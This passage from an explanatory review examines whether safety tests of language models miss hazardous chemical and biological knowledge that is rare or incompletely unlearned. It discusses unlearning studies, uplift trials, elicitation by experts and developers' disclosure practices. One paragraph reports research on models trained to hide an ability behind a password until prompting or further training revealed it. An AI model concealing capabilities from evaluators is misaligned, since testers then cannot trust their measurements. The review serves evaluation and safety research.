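For example, unlearning greatly lowered one model's confidence that the architects B+H had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model still treated it as true that B+H was known for its work with Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The rating model could infer the original fact from these two facts.

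Each method came in several versions, for 40 settings in all. In 33 of them, unlearning effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the test included related facts than when it covered only the fact itself. Some of these drops were tiny in absolute terms, because unlearning had barely worked on the direct question either. One method's score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007.

The more informative settings are those where unlearning worked on the direct question without badly damaging neighbouring facts. In the best two, effectiveness fell from 0.70 to 0.53 and from 0.69 to 0.59, so related facts preserved a moderate amount of the knowledge that direct questions suggested was gone. The highest scores, above 0.9, came from settings that also disrupted much of the models' other knowledge about the same subjects.

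Facts that the model accepted with low confidence contributed to these results. When Wei and colleagues counted only high-confidence facts, unlearning seemed more effective because fewer supporting facts remained. A test that excludes low-confidence answers can therefore miss facts that become useful when combined.

A more capable model did the reasoning, and the researchers used an existing database to decide which related facts to ask about, so the result doesn't show that the tested model could make the inference itself. It is closer to a measure of what a well-informed person could reconstruct with the model's help. For a safety test, that may be more relevant than whether the model can recall the fact.

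*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that earlier studies also found erased facts persisting through logical connections and rewordings. It describes a stricter goal called deep unlearning, in which nobody can infer the fact from what the model still knows. For some facts, that may be impossible without also removing much harmless knowledge.

Unlearned facts are only a rough model for rare ones. In both cases, a direct question may fail to elicit a fact that is in the weights. But an unlearned fact was easy to recall until later training suppressed it, whereas a rare fact may have been stored only weakly from the start. These studies therefore don't show how often direct questions miss rare facts that are in the weights.

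### Whether hard-to-elicit knowledge matters

Some knowledge may be so hard to elicit that it makes no practical difference. If a model gives the right answer once in a hundred attempts, a user who doesn't know the answer has to pick it out from many wrong ones. A beginner will usually fail, and each wrong choice can waste weeks of laboratory work.

Reflection AI's uplift study gives this argument some support. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. Both models had beaten the human reference scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests, yet nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero. Even knowledge that the models could readily produce was rarely enough for these users to score above zero. But one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total points. The study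 was too small to show how often such exceptions occur, and it covered only one task.

The argument is weaker for experts, who can give a model detailed context and reject implausible answers. Suppose a model gives 200 answers to a question and two are right. A beginner choosing at random has a 1% chance of picking a right one. An expert who can rule out 95% of the wrong answers without losing the right ones would choose from about 12 and have a 17% chance. The expert's questions will also tend to resemble the specialised text from which the model learned the fact. On WikiProfile, restoring that context made facts much easier to recall.

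On the other hand, experts often already know the critical facts or can find them in the literature. Hard-to-elicit knowledge matters most to people who know enough to ask good questions and check the answers but lack one particular fact. This group is probably small, though more capable than the beginners in most uplift studies.

How much a model adds to an ordinary search also depends on the fact. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model needs a search tool to find harmful information, its user could have run the search directly. Search helps least with facts that few pages mention and that people don't know how to look for. A model that has stored such a fact may offer something that search doesn't, even though it will also have more trouble recalling it.

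Software that checks answers automatically can reduce the need for an expert. In the easier of the two long tasks that Beam attempted, a program could verify every solution, so a user could run the model repeatedly and keep whatever passed. Most facts about laboratory work can't be checked that easily. How much rare outputs matter depends more on how easily they can be checked than on how often they appear.

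Elicitation methods also improve after a model's release. *The Elicitation Game* notes numerous cases in which people elicited previously hidden abilities from models, sometimes long after release. Its experiments used models deliberately trained to hide an ability behind a password. Prompting revealed the ability on multiple-choice questions, but for one kind of model, only further training revealed it on a coding task. The choice of method can therefore determine whether a test finds an ability, though a deliberately hidden ability may behave quite differently from a rare fact.

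A developer that controls access to its model can respond to such discoveries by adding filters, as Amazon did after its uplift study, but the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The distinction between missing and unrecalled knowledge is therefore especially important for open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data resisted far more tampering than models whose knowledge was suppressed after training, as one would expect if the knowledge had never entered the weights.

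Answers too rare to appear in a test may still appear over millions of queries. But most of those queries will come from people with no interest in weapons, so the total number overstates the risk. The relevant number is how many attempts will come from people who want the information, and nobody outside the developer is likely to have a good estimate of it.

It seems reasonable to treat hard-to-elicit knowledge as a smaller risk than knowledge a model gives readily, but still as a risk. Some developers have taken precautions without proof of danger. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as activating stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training. They also quote OpenAI's precautionary decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Precautions like these rely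 less on tests finding every dangerous fact.

### What developers disclose about their efforts

A low score is informative only if readers know how hard the tester tried to get a higher one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It finds that reports often give outsiders too little information to judge the tests' quality. A related paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compares three developers' spring 2025 reports with the standard to identify where more detail would help.

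Reflection's report gives the reasoning effort, the maximum answer length, the number of runs, the tools and time limits for long tasks, and the treatment of refusals. It also explains a small correction for answers in a slightly wrong format, which would otherwise have looked like ignorance. Most of its sections state what the test can't show.

Krishna and colleagues report Nova 2.0 Lite's best result from three levels of reasoning effort, which is sensible when the aim is to find the most a model can do. But their description of the WMDP tests doesn't give the prompts or the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether better prompts or more attempts would have raised the scores.

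Reflection bases its safety decision on marginal risk, the danger Beam adds beyond what other open-weight models already pose. It found that Beam's scores were generally within the range of those models' scores and rated the added risk as limited. Errors that affect all models equally, such as clues in the answer options, distort this comparison less than they would a fixed threshold. But the comparison can't detect an obscure fact that Beam has stored and the others haven't, because a single fact barely changes a score. ElephantBench suggests that such differences between models are common, at least for harmless facts.

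The evidence that rarity causes tests to miss dangerous facts is still indirect. WikiProfile covers harmless facts from Wikipedia, and the unlearning studies cover facts that researchers had tried to remove. The Amazon and Reflection reports give overall scores for their knowledge tests but don't break them down by how common the knowledge is. For a direct test, testers would start with a confidential list of dangerous facts and estimate how many training documents state each one. They would then ask about each fact using the same types of questions as WikiProfile, and publish only the totals.

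Researchers could first try this with harmless but specialised facts about biology. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained would work well because the training data is public, so anyone can count the relevant documents. Testing their filtered models would also show how often a model answers correctly despite having seen few of those documents.
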